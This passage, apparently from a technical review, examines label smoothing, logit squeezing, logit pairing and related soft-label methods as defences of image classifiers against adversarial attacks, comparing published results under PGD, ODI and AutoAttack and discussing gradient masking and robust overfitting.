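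Temperature scaling can't do much about this because it rescales the logits of every image by the same factor. Xia and colleagues instead used logit normalisation. For each image, they subtracted the average logit from every logit, divided the largest result by a measure of their overall size, and used that as the confidence score. This recovered most of the loss for smoothed networks and had little effect on networks trained with one-hot labels.

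The table stops at α = 0.3, which gives a target gap of 7.8 on ImageNet's thousand classes. The trend suggests that α = 0.9 would be worse, but it may not hold if the logits cluster as tightly as they do on CIFAR-10.

Smoothing can also make a network a poor teacher. In knowledge distillation, a smaller network learns from a larger one's output probabilities, including how it ranks the wrong classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues' student reached 65.32% accuracy with a teacher trained on one-hot labels, 64.10% with no teacher, and only 54.17% with a smoothed teacher (apparently α = 0.9), even though the smoothed teacher was more accurate than the one-hot teacher. Part of the damage may come from the distillation temperature of 30, which would have made the smoothed teacher's output probabilities almost uniform because its logits already spanned a narrow range.

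### How many inputs must be attacked

Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the images that a network receives. Its average accuracy is then

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

The two networks of Fu and colleagues have clean accuracies of 94.74% with smoothing and 86.83% with adversarial training, a difference of 7.91 points. Under ODI, the attack with 20 specially chosen starting points, they keep 0.15% and 49.13%, a difference of 48.98 points the other way. They break even when

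7.91 × (1 − q) = 48.98 × q,

which gives q = 13.9%. If the attacker alters more than about one image in seven, adversarial training has the higher average accuracy.

| Attack | Success against smoothing | Success against adversarial training | Adversarial training is ahead when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 21.0% | 41.0% | never |
| MultiTargeted | 73.6% | 42.0% | 23.8% |
| APGD-CE | 92.8% | 43.2% | 15.7% |
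| ODI | 99.8% | 43.4% | 13.9% |
| PGD transfer from an ordinary network | 91.4% | 1.9% | 9.3% |

*Attack success rates and break-even shares, calculated from the CIFAR-10 results of Fu and colleagues.*

Under 20-step PGD, the smoothed network is more accurate than the adversarially trained one on both clean and attacked images, so it does better whatever share of images is attacked. Which defence does better therefore depends on the attack. The transfer attack does less damage to the smoothed network than ODI does, but it has the lowest break-even share because it hardly affects the adversarially trained network.

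The comparison should also include an ordinary network, which had a clean accuracy of 95.44% and a robust accuracy of zero under 20-step PGD. Under an attack as strong as ODI, the ordinary network has the highest average accuracy up to q = 14.9%, and adversarial training has the highest above that. Smoothing is not the best of the three at any value of q. Compared with the ordinary network, it loses 0.70 points on clean images and gains only 0.15 on attacked ones.

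Summers and Dinneen's results are more favourable to smoothing. Under their 1,000-step PGD attack, smoothing is the best choice when q is between 6.5% and 22.6%. Their adversarially trained network had only 75.8% clean accuracy, partly because they trained it on adversarial examples alone, and their smoothed network still had 7.2% robust accuracy. A stronger attack might reduce that 7.2% to zero and eliminate the range in which smoothing is best.

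Average accuracy also treats every mistake as equally serious. If a mistake on an attacked image does c times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one, the break-even point under ODI becomes

q/(1 − q) = 7.91/(48.98 × c).

With c = 10, adversarial training does less harm overall once the attacker alters more than 1.6% of the images. An attacker who chooses which images to alter will probably choose the ones where a mistake matters most.

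Fu and colleagues think smoothing is still worth trying where someone needs "a relatively low level of defense" quickly and easily. Their figures support this only if most attackers use weak methods. If every image were attacked with either 20-step PGD or the stronger ODI, smoothing would beat adversarial training only when PGD made up more than about two thirds of the attacks. Relying on attackers to choose the weaker method would be risky, since the stronger ones are public.

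### Choosing α

Fu and colleagues chose α = 0.9 based on its score against 20-step PGD, but the ODI attack then fooled the network on nearly every image. Tuning a defence against one weak attack can therefore select for gradient masking instead of robustness.

The noise experiments show that this kind of tuning can also waste clean accuracy. With α = 0.95 and 160,000 iterations, raising σ from 20 to 30 added about 11 points to accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy but slightly lowered accuracy under the margin loss. An engineer who used only cross-entropy would choose the network with σ = 30 and lose 2.2 points of clean accuracy without gaining robustness.

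A safer method is to run the full sequence of attacks described earlier on every candidate, using images kept apart from the final test set. If accuracy under attack is close to zero at every α, a large α has no defensive benefit. The engineer can then choose α for clean accuracy, calibration and the ability to refuse doubtful images, which may call for different values. For the ResNeXt on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was highest at α = 0.9, but calibration was better with no smoothing at all.

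## Other soft targets and direct penalties on logits

The smoothing factor sets how much probability to move from the true class, but the other classes need not receive equal shares. Researchers have moved it to a single wrong class or to extra classes that match no real category, and some have used a second classifier to set the shares. Others keep the labels unchanged and penalise large logits directly. None of these methods has yet made an image classifier much more robust against strong attacks unless the classifier was also trained on adversarial examples.

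### Sending the mass to chosen classes

Goibert and Dohmatob consider every label that leaves at least 1 − s on the true class. Any such label has the form

label = (1 − s) × one-hot + s × q′,

where q′ is a probability distribution over the classes. When q′ is even over the nine wrong classes of a ten-class problem, s = 0.4 corresponds to α = 0.44. For any q′, the loss is

one-hot cross-entropy + s × (z(t) − Σ q′(k) z(k)).

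The penalty is the true class's logit minus the q′-weighted average of the logits, so q′ determines which logit gaps the penalty narrows.

Besides the even spread, three other versions recompute q′ from the network's current logits. Adversarial label smoothing gives all the smoothing mass to the class with the lowest logit. This produces the highest loss of any permitted label, so the method resembles adversarial training with the label altered instead of the image. Finding the worst label requires no search and adds almost nothing to training time. Second-best smoothing gives the mass to the highest-scoring wrong class. Boltzmann smoothing divides it among the wrong classes in proportion to e^(−z(k)/T), which reproduces adversarial smoothing when the temperature T is near zero and the even spread when T is very high.

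Suppose a cat picture has logits of 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog", 0 for "frog" and −1 for "ship", and s = 0.4. Adversarial smoothing gives 0.4 to "ship", and second-best smoothing gives 0.4 to "dog". Boltzmann smoothing with T = 1 gives 0.28 to "ship", 0.10 to "frog" and 0.01 to "dog".

For images that the network can fit, adversarial and Boltzmann smoothing should lead to the same logits as an even spread. Extra mass raises the lowest logit until another class is lowest, and this repeats until all the wrong-class logits are equal. With ten classes and s = 0.4, the target gap between the correct logit and each wrong one is ln(0.6 × 9/0.4), or 2.60. Second-best smoothing sets a gap of only ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to one wrong class and keeps pushing the other eight logits down without limit, so it does not keep the logits within a narrow range.

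### Results up to s = 0.4

Goibert and Dohmatob report figures for s = 0.005, 0.1 and 0.4. They attacked the models with FGSM, its iterated form BIM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary of a linear approximation to the model.

| Where the mass goes | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | SVHN, clean | SVHN, BIM at 0.05 | MNIST, BIM at 0.4 |
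|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to the wrong classes | 89.5% | 15.9% | 88.9% | 32.2% | 16.5% |
| Lowest logit (adversarial) | 88.9% | 20.5% | 87.9% | 47.0% | 48.4% |
| Boltzmann mix | 89.7% | 23.1% | 84.1% | 26.6% | 38.9% |
| Second-best class | 84.0% | 10.6% | 81.6% | 20.0% | 7.2% |
| No smoothing | 88.6% | 1.5% | 88.4% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | not trained | not trained | 83.1% | 41.9% | 49.8% |

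*Accuracy at s = 0.4, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the small LeNet network on the other two sets. BIM budgets are shares of the full brightness range.*

Second-best smoothing had the lowest clean accuracy, as expected from its tiny target gap. Adversarial smoothing could also sharply reduce clean accuracy. With s = 0.4, a LeNet on CIFAR-10 classified only 14.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 63.5% without smoothing.

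Goibert and Dohmatob prefer the adversarial and Boltzmann versions but say the differences are not major. They found that T hardly mattered and suggest 0.001, which makes the two versions practically identical. If they used that value for these figures, the 20-point difference between the two on SVHN is mostly variation between training runs, and the table can't be used to rank the methods.

Goibert and Dohmatob acknowledge that they ran too few iterations of the Carlini-Wagner attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and the SVHN network, and write that more "would have broken the models". Their attack also had no fixed budget, so the remaining accuracy in the Carlini-Wagner figures mainly reflects when the attack stopped.

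The BIM results on MNIST are also suspect, because the attack on the smoothed network almost certainly stalled. With only s = 0.005 spread evenly, doubling the attack budget from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered accuracy from 81.7% to just 81.5%, while the adversarially trained network fell from 94.0% to 49.8%. Narrow logits can't explain the stall, because the target gap at s = 0.005 is about 7.5.

Goibert and Dohmatob also claim that smoothing always made the networks more robust than ordinary training did. Their DeepFool results on SVHN contradict this, since 11 of the 12 smoothed networks had lower accuracy than the ordinary network's 3.1%.

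### Logit squeezing

A more direct way to keep logits small is to penalise their size. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced this as logit squeezing. Shafahi and colleagues write the loss as

cross-entropy + β‖z‖,

where ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared logits in a mini-batch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step.

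Label smoothing penalises only differences between logits, while squeezing pulls every logit towards zero. The outcome is still similar for an image that the network can fit. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the image's squared logits, the wrong-class logits again become equal, and the target gap m matches that of a smoothing factor α when λ = α/m. For α = 0.9 and ten classes, λ is about 1.2.

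Shafahi and colleagues did not square the norm, which makes squeezing more fragile because the penalty's pull does not weaken as the logits shrink, as a squared penalty's would. If the losses are summed over a mini-batch of B images, the best solution for ten classes is to set every logit to zero once β exceeds 0.95√B, or 6.7 for 50 images. On MNIST, with noise of σ = 0.5, clean accuracy fell from 99.18% at β = 5 to 12.93% at β = 10. They say that a large β often broke training, unlike heavy smoothing.

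When combined with Gaussian noise, both penalties shrank the gradients, but squeezing mostly made the angles between them more varied, with little or none of the alignment that smoothing produced. Squeezing with noise also widened the logit gap, which should improve robustness according to the linear estimate. Without noise, squeezing did not widen the gap, and a squeezed MNIST network had 0.00% accuracy under PGD.

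### The squeezed CIFAR-10 network

The squeezed network that Shafahi and colleagues tested for gradient masking used β = 10 and noise of σ = 30. Its clean accuracy was 90.49%, about three points above that of the adversarially trained network. Under 20-step PGD, its accuracy was 52.30% with cross-entropy and 49.73% with the margin loss, about six and three points above the adversarially trained network, respectively.

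Extra steps hurt this network much more than restarts did. With the margin loss, accuracy had already fallen to 45.33% after 40 steps, then fell to 42.36% after 100 and only to 40.94% after 1,000. The nine restarts used only cross-entropy, and no test combined many restarts with the margin loss and 1,000 steps, so the network's true accuracy under attack may be far below 40.94%. Shafahi and colleagues concede that this network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such strong attacks.

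Their test with larger budgets is less reassuring than they suggest. Accuracy fell to zero at 255/255, but it was still 14.48% at 50/255 after 30 steps. The network trained with pixel reweighting kept only 10.70% accuracy at 16/255. A squeezed network is unlikely to be more robust at three times that budget, so the attack was probably missing adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-100, a network trained with logit squeezing had 37.08% accuracy under 7-step PGD and 26.00% under 200-step PGD, compared with 20.08% and 16.50% for an adversarially trained network. However, the adversarially trained network was trained against only two-step attacks, and both tests used only the cross-entropy loss.

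### Logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues proposed logit squeezing alongside two forms of logit pairing. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the squared difference between the logits of each training image and those of an attacked version of it. Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to random pairs of unmodified images, so it needs no attack. They reported that adversarial pairing raised ImageNet accuracy under a white-box PGD attack from 1.5% to 27.9%.

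Summers and Dinneen argue that much of the benefit of adversarial logit pairing comes from shrinking the logits. Pairing penalises the squared differences between the logits for an original image and those for its attacked version. An attack lowers the true class's logit, so pairing raises that logit on the attacked image and lowers it on the original. Adversarial training already raises it on the attacked image, so the main effect that pairing adds is to lower it on the original. Scaling down all the logits also reduces the penalty, and halving them cuts it to a quarter.

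Their measurements support this account. On clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial pairing reduced the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Under 10-step PGD, adding squeezing to ordinary adversarial training recovered slightly more than half of pairing's gain. Adding it to a network already trained with pairing made the network less robust. A 10-step attack is a weak test of squeezing combined with adversarial training, and the 2020 paper *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* still describes the effect of the combination as unclear.

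### Independent tests of squeezing and pairing

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept the perturbation budget of 16/255 but ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps instead of the default 20. When the attack targeted a random wrong class, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted that class for 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

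Kannan and colleagues replied that their 27.9% came from different, unreleased models, but the attack still shows that the released model had almost no robustness. Mosbach and colleagues point out that its training applied the cross-entropy loss only to clean images, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend combining logit pairing with adversarial training.

Mosbach and colleagues, whose squeezing results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are given above, also tested clean pairing and both versions of adversarial pairing. They added a third dataset, Tiny ImageNet, which is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

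| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairing and noise | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Squeezing and noise | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial pairing, clean cross-entropy | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Half adversarial training | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| Half adversarial training and pairing | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
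| Full adversarial training | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| Full adversarial training and pairing | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

*Robust accuracy under default PGD and under the strongest PGD attack of Mosbach and colleagues, on 1,000 images. Budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for the others. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack aimed at a random class.*

Clean pairing and squeezing failed on all three datasets. Adversarial pairing added between 1.7 and 4.1 points when half of the training images were adversarial, but gave no clear benefit when all of them were. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that even these gains could come from a loss surface that is harder to search. They also found that SPSA, a gradient-free attack, could not replace tuning PGD. SPSA left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with large steps and many restarts left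 it with 5.0%.

### Virtual classes

Zhou and colleagues, whose measurements of accuracy and calibration appeared above, wanted to avoid forcing all the wrong-class logits to be equal. They add V extra outputs to the network and use the label

- 1 − α for the true class,
- 0 for each wrong class,
- α/V for each virtual class.

The network predicts only among the K real classes. With ten real classes, ten virtual ones and α = 0.9, the true class gets 0.1 and each virtual class gets 0.09. The target logit gap between the true class and a virtual class is only 0.11, while the gap to a wrong real class has no finite target. For an image of a dog, the "cat" logit can stay higher than the "ship" logit, and the true class's softmax probability over the real classes can still approach 1.

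Virtual labels removed the main side effects of heavy smoothing. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, the calibration error was 1.0 point, compared with 75.6 for the usual smoothed labels. On CIFAR-100, the best ResNeXt had 79.84% clean accuracy, compared with 78.18% for label smoothing and 76.54% for one-hot labels. Students trained by knowledge distillation also did better when their teachers were trained with virtual labels.

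Zhou and colleagues tested robustness only in combination with adversarial training, using 20-step PGD, a Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. AutoAttack targets nine classes with high logits, but some or all of these may be virtual, and raising a virtual logit can't change the prediction. They therefore also ran an extended version that targets all K + V − 1 other classes.

| Training method | One-hot, either version | Virtual labels, AutoAttack | Virtual labels, extended |
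|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.88% | 54.72% | 53.16% |
| TRADES | 54.01% | 57.11% | 54.80% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 56.20% | 60.68% | 57.34% |
| Robust self-training | 59.57% | 62.24% | 59.94% |

*Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.*

The extended attack removed more than half of each apparent gain, leaving 0.37 to 1.28 points. Much of the extra accuracy came from attacks aimed at the wrong targets, although Zhou and colleagues say this is not ordinary gradient masking. An attacker could also delete the virtual outputs before computing any loss, because they play no part in the prediction. The first row is the fairest comparison because in the other three, Zhou and colleagues also gave the robustness term in the loss more weight when they used virtual labels.

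### Labels softened by a second classifier

Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, use a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to soften the labels for Android malware detection. Each app has a label y of 1 for malware or 0 for harmless, and the forest estimates its probability f(x) of being malware. The new label is

(1 − λ)y + λf(x).

If λ = 0.2 and the forest gives a malicious app a probability of 0.7, its label becomes 0.94. An app keeps its hard label if the forest gives its true class a probability of 1. Labels are therefore softened more when the forest gives the true class a lower probability, and even λ = 1 can leave some information about the class.

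The attacks also differ from those on images. The detector represents each app as a list of about 1.46 million yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker sees the detector's confidence scores, can query it without limit, and may change up to 25, 50 or 100 features.

| Training | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
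| λ = 0.2 | 77.4% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| λ = 0.4 | 79.3% | 16.4% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Adversarial training, up to 75 changes | 81.4% | 31.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% |

*Share of malicious apps detected, from Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues.*

Softening with λ = 0.2 helped most against small changes. At 100 changes, it beat hard labels by only seven apps out of the 1,250 malicious ones in the test set. Softening also increased the number of false alarms among 5,000 harmless apps, from 19 with hard labels to 23 at λ = 0.2 and 39 at λ = 0.4. Part of the gain may therefore come from the softened networks classifying apps in general as malicious more often.

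The full DeepTrust system won the attack track of a 2025 malware detection competition, detecting 19.9% of malicious apps after 100 changes, compared with 5.4% for the runner-up. It combined softened labels at λ = 0.5 with adversarial training, an anomaly detector and a sequence of networks, so the result does not show how much the softened labels contributed.

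## Smoothed labels inside adversarial training

Adversarial training uses labels for images that an attack has already altered. Training on these images provides most of the robustness, so smoothing only has to keep the network from becoming overconfident. Smoothing factors of about 0.1 to 0.3 work best and add less than one percentage point of robust accuracy. Softening the label differently for each image can add more, partly because it reduces robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls as training continues.

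### A target for attacked images

Label smoothing alone applies the target logit gap only to the original training images, and Fu and colleagues concluded that it "does not bring real robustness". Adversarial training applies the same target to the most damaging image that the training attack can find within the budget. At α = 0.2 with ten classes, the loss on that image is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by 3.71. With a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even though adversarially trained networks misclassify about half of all attacked test images.

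Adversarial training can use the smoothed label in the loss, in the training attack, or in both. This choice matters more as α grows. As explained earlier, an attack that uses the smoothed label can take its direction from small errors in the network's fit. The network may then learn to resist only badly aimed attacks.

### The best factor is small

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples and smoothing factors from 0 to 0.4.

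| Smoothing | ResNet-18, clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 82.69% | 54.04% | 48.76% | 85.96% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 82.73% | 54.22% | 49.20% | 86.09% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 82.51% | 54.34% | 49.24% | 85.99% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
| 0.4 | 82.39% | 54.13% | 48.83% | 86.19% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

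*Accuracy of adversarially trained networks at a budget of 8/255, from Pang and colleagues.*

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Under AutoAttack, smoothing raised accuracy by at most 0.73 points for the smaller network and 0.81 for the larger one. An accuracy measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point, so these results can't show whether a smoothing factor of 0.2 is better or worse than 0.3. Every smoothed network did slightly better than its unsmoothed counterpart, though, so a small benefit is likely. Pang and colleagues recommend a factor of 0.1 to 0.2 and warn that too much smoothing can reduce robustness.

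For the WideResNet, accuracy under PGD kept rising up to a smoothing factor of 0.4, while accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 0.2. The difference is only a few tenths of a point, but gradient masking would produce a difference in the same direction. For this reason, Pang and colleagues advise careful testing of any defence that uses smoothing.

Other training settings matter much more than label smoothing. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, about seven times the largest gain from smoothing. With a larger WideResNet and a smoother activation function, label smoothing no longer helped. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.64% without smoothing, 53.66% at a smoothing factor of 0.1 and 53.39% at 0.2. A gain of a point or two can therefore be credited to softer labels only if the other settings are kept the same.

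Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps by calibrating the network's confidence. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't predict the best smoothing factor. At α = 0.2, the target confidence is 82%, close to the clean accuracy of the ResNet-18. However, the loss applies to attacked images, and the network classifies only about 54% of attacked test images correctly. Matching that figure would take an α of about 0.5, well above the best values in the table.

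Smoothing may also make training easier. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies attacks that can change only a limited number of pixels, and attributes part of the benefit of soft labels to a loss that changes less steeply. The paper measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights. This smoothness differs from a loss that is flat around an image, which can mislead an attacker.

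Uniform smoothing does not always help. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes an experiment with extra CIFAR-10-like images labelled by another classifier. Some of those labels were wrong, and smoothing them was meant to reduce the effect of the errors. Instead, smoothing lowered robust accuracy, and the results showed no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

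### Low-temperature distillation

Uniform smoothing gives "truck" and "bird" the same share of the label for a picture of an automobile. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, take the shares from a teacher, an ordinary network trained on clean images with one-hot labels. A higher teacher temperature T gives softer labels. Their training loss has two parts:

cross-entropy(clean output, teacher's label) + λ × difference(attacked output, clean output).

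The second part comes from TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier, and penalises any change the attack makes to the network's output probabilities. The value of λ is about 6.

Chen and Lee designed the method to avoid the vanishing gradients of defensive distillation. They raise only the teacher's temperature. The student's temperature stays the same during and after training, so its logits keep the same scale.

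| Teacher's temperature | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 3 | 85.48% | 55.03% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 8 | 85.23% | 54.63% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |
| 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% |

*WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, from Chen and Lee.*

At T = 15, the network had no robust accuracy, even though its training included attacks. Its clean accuracy was 94.72%, almost identical to the 94.74% that Fu and colleagues measured for smoothing alone. Chen and Lee report that accuracy under the training attack was close to 100% in such cases, so the attack had stopped producing adversarial examples for the network to learn from.

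These temperatures can be roughly converted to values of α. Fu and colleagues found that the logits of an ordinary WideResNet-34-10 covered a range of 20. If the teacher's true-class logit typically leads by 15 to 20, T = 5 gives labels about as soft as α = 0.16 to 0.34, and T = 15 gives labels about as soft as α = 0.78 to 0.85. The best temperature would then correspond to mild smoothing, and the collapse would correspond to the heavy smoothing used without adversarial training.

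The second part of the loss suggests one reason for the collapse. Suppose an attack swaps the probabilities of the true class and one wrong class. For a network that fits labels with α = 0.2, the difference between the two outputs, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

(0.82 − 0.02) × ln(0.82/0.02) = 2.97.

At α = 0.8, a successful attack raises the network's loss by only 0.25, about a twelfth as much. Keeping the student's temperature fixed doesn't prevent this, because the labels themselves weaken the penalty.

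The gain at moderate temperatures is real but may be smaller than it looks. The TRADES figure of 53.08% appears to come from a public leaderboard. Pang and colleagues got between 53.80% and 54.64% from TRADES with the same architecture, mainly by changing the weight decay. Distillation at T = 5 improves on those results by between 0.45 and 1.29 points.

Chen and Lee also combined their labels with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the training images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.17% to 56.90%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.36% to 85.21%. On CIFAR-100, both rose, from 28.86% to 31.13% under AutoAttack and from 60.38% to 64.32% on clean images. On ImageNet, their larger network reached 42.08% under AutoAttack and 68.10% on clean images, compared with 38.14% and 68.46% for the best competing network of the same size.

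### Hard examples and robust overfitting

In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks soon after the learning rate is cut and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Lee and colleagues trace much of this decline to hard examples, the images that the network misclassifies most often during training.

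Adversarially trained networks classified up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack if they had trained on those images, and 0% if they had not. They classified many easy images correctly under attack even without having trained on them. The networks had evidently memorised the hard images, and doing so taught them little that they could use on others.

Removing the 10,000 hardest training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. To avoid this loss, Lee and colleagues keep the hard images and soften their labels, a method they call difficulty-proportional label smoothing. For the first 90 epochs, they count how often the network misclassifies each clean training image, then rescale the counts to scores from 0 to 1. The easiest image keeps its one-hot label. If the hardest image's label assigns 0.6 to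 the true class, the label of an image with a score of 0.5 assigns it 0.8, and the nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.2 equally.

| Dataset and labels | Clean | PGD | Adaptive auto attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-hot | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 57.20% | 51.99% |
| CIFAR-10, by difficulty | 87.13% | 58.43% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100, one-hot | 62.88% | 31.82% | 27.36% |
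| CIFAR-100, uniform smoothing | 63.02% | 32.26% | 27.67% |
| CIFAR-100, by difficulty | 62.95% | 35.10% | 29.33% |
| SVHN, one-hot | 92.96% | 52.88% | 35.20% |
| SVHN, uniform smoothing | 92.65% | 66.20% | 38.44% |
| SVHN, by difficulty | 92.94% | 76.53% | 42.01% |

*Results of Lee and colleagues for adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255.*

The uniformly smoothed networks used the same average amount of smoothing, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the smoothing is distributed. On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing added 0.19 points under the stronger attack, while smoothing by difficulty added 2.23. That attack, adaptive auto attack, adjusts its starting points as it runs. It differs from AutoAttack, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Pang's group or Chen and Lee.

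The SVHN results should be read with more caution. Smoothing by difficulty added almost 24 points under PGD but fewer than seven under adaptive auto attack, which is stronger. With these smoothed labels, PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 34% of the test images, compared with about 18% for one-hot labels.

Lee and colleagues' case for smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty rests on the experiments. They also offer a proof, but it does not support a gradual scale. In their simplified model, the quantity to minimise is linear in the amount of smoothing, and each amount must lie between fixed limits. The minimum therefore lies at those limits, with full smoothing for some images and none for others.

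Surface smoothing adversarial training follows the opposite rule, smoothing labels more for images farther from the decision boundary. Its premise is that strong smoothing flattens the loss surface but is harmful for images near the boundary. The loss formula gives this some support, since heavy smoothing greatly weakens the correction where the network is undecided.

Lee and colleagues found the reverse. Robust accuracy rose when they moved a tenth of the label to the wrong classes only for hard images, and fell when they did so for easier ones. The two rules may partly conflict because they measure different things. An image that the network gets wrong for 90 epochs may be mislabelled or unlike the rest of its class, in which case a weaker correction helps. An ordinary image that lies near the boundary may need the full correction.

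### Labels that sharpen during training

Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, avoid a separately trained teacher. Their teacher is a running average of the student's own weights, updated throughout training. The new label for an image is

λ × teacher's probabilities + (1 − λ) × one-hot label.

During training, they lower the temperature of the teacher's probabilities and raise λ from 0.7 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At the start, the teacher has learned little and the temperature is high, so its probabilities are nearly uniform. The labels are then close to those from ordinary smoothing with α = 0.7, which would be very heavy if kept throughout training. Later, the teacher's probabilities become sharper and differ from image to image.

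The method reduces λ, the teacher's weight in the label, when the teacher is wrong. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the teacher assigns a cat picture a probability of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The difference of 0.2 lowers λ to 0.6, and the label becomes 0.58 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog". The true class always keeps the largest share of the label. Both the training attack and the loss use this label.

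| Dataset and method | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end | Clean, best | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 48.81% | 43.19% | 82.52% | 83.77% |
| with annealed labels | 50.38% | 47.18% | 82.41% | 85.08% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% | 48.17% | 82.95% | 82.42% |
| with annealed labels | 51.02% | 50.40% | 83.40% | 83.76% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 24.95% | 19.66% | 55.81% | 56.58% |
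| with annealed labels | 26.87% | 24.23% | 56.10% | 56.95% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71% | 23.78% | 56.37% | 56.01% |
| with annealed labels | 26.42% | 25.15% | 56.54% | 54.42% |

*ResNet-18 results of Wu and colleagues. "Best" is the point in training with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD.*

Annealed labels reduced overfitting more than they raised peak accuracy. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they added 1.57 points at the peak and 3.99 at the end of training. But with TRADES on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell slightly more after the peak with annealed labels than without them. Stopping training at the peak already avoids much of the overfitting, so the gain there is the fairer measure of what the labels add.

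Wu and colleagues argue that uniform smoothing ignores each image's content, and that too much of it makes classes harder to distinguish and can mask gradients. Their main comparison does not include a uniformly smoothed network. Smoothing improved Pang's ResNet-18, which had the same clean accuracy without it, by at most 0.73 points under AutoAttack. Annealed labels therefore seem better, but the two figures come from separate studies.

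### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers an explanation for why smoothed labels help. Some features are shared between classes, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. A wheel helps a network rule out birds and frogs, but it also raises the "truck" logit on a picture of an automobile. With one-hot labels, any probability on "truck" adds to the loss. Once training has reduced the loss far enough, the easiest way to reduce it further is to rely less on wheels and more on features found only in automobiles. The network then loses evidence that would have helped it classify attacked test images.

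To measure how much classes share features, Wei and colleagues multiplied each feature in the penultimate layer by its weight for the image's true class. They averaged these products for each feature over the attacked test images of each class and calculated how similar the averages were between classes. A high similarity means that the network uses many of the same features for both classes. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, sharing increased until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108, and had fallen considerably by the end. With labels from a teacher, classes shared features to a similar extent in the best and final networks. They also found that sharing fell more when the training budget was larger, which is when overfitting is worse.

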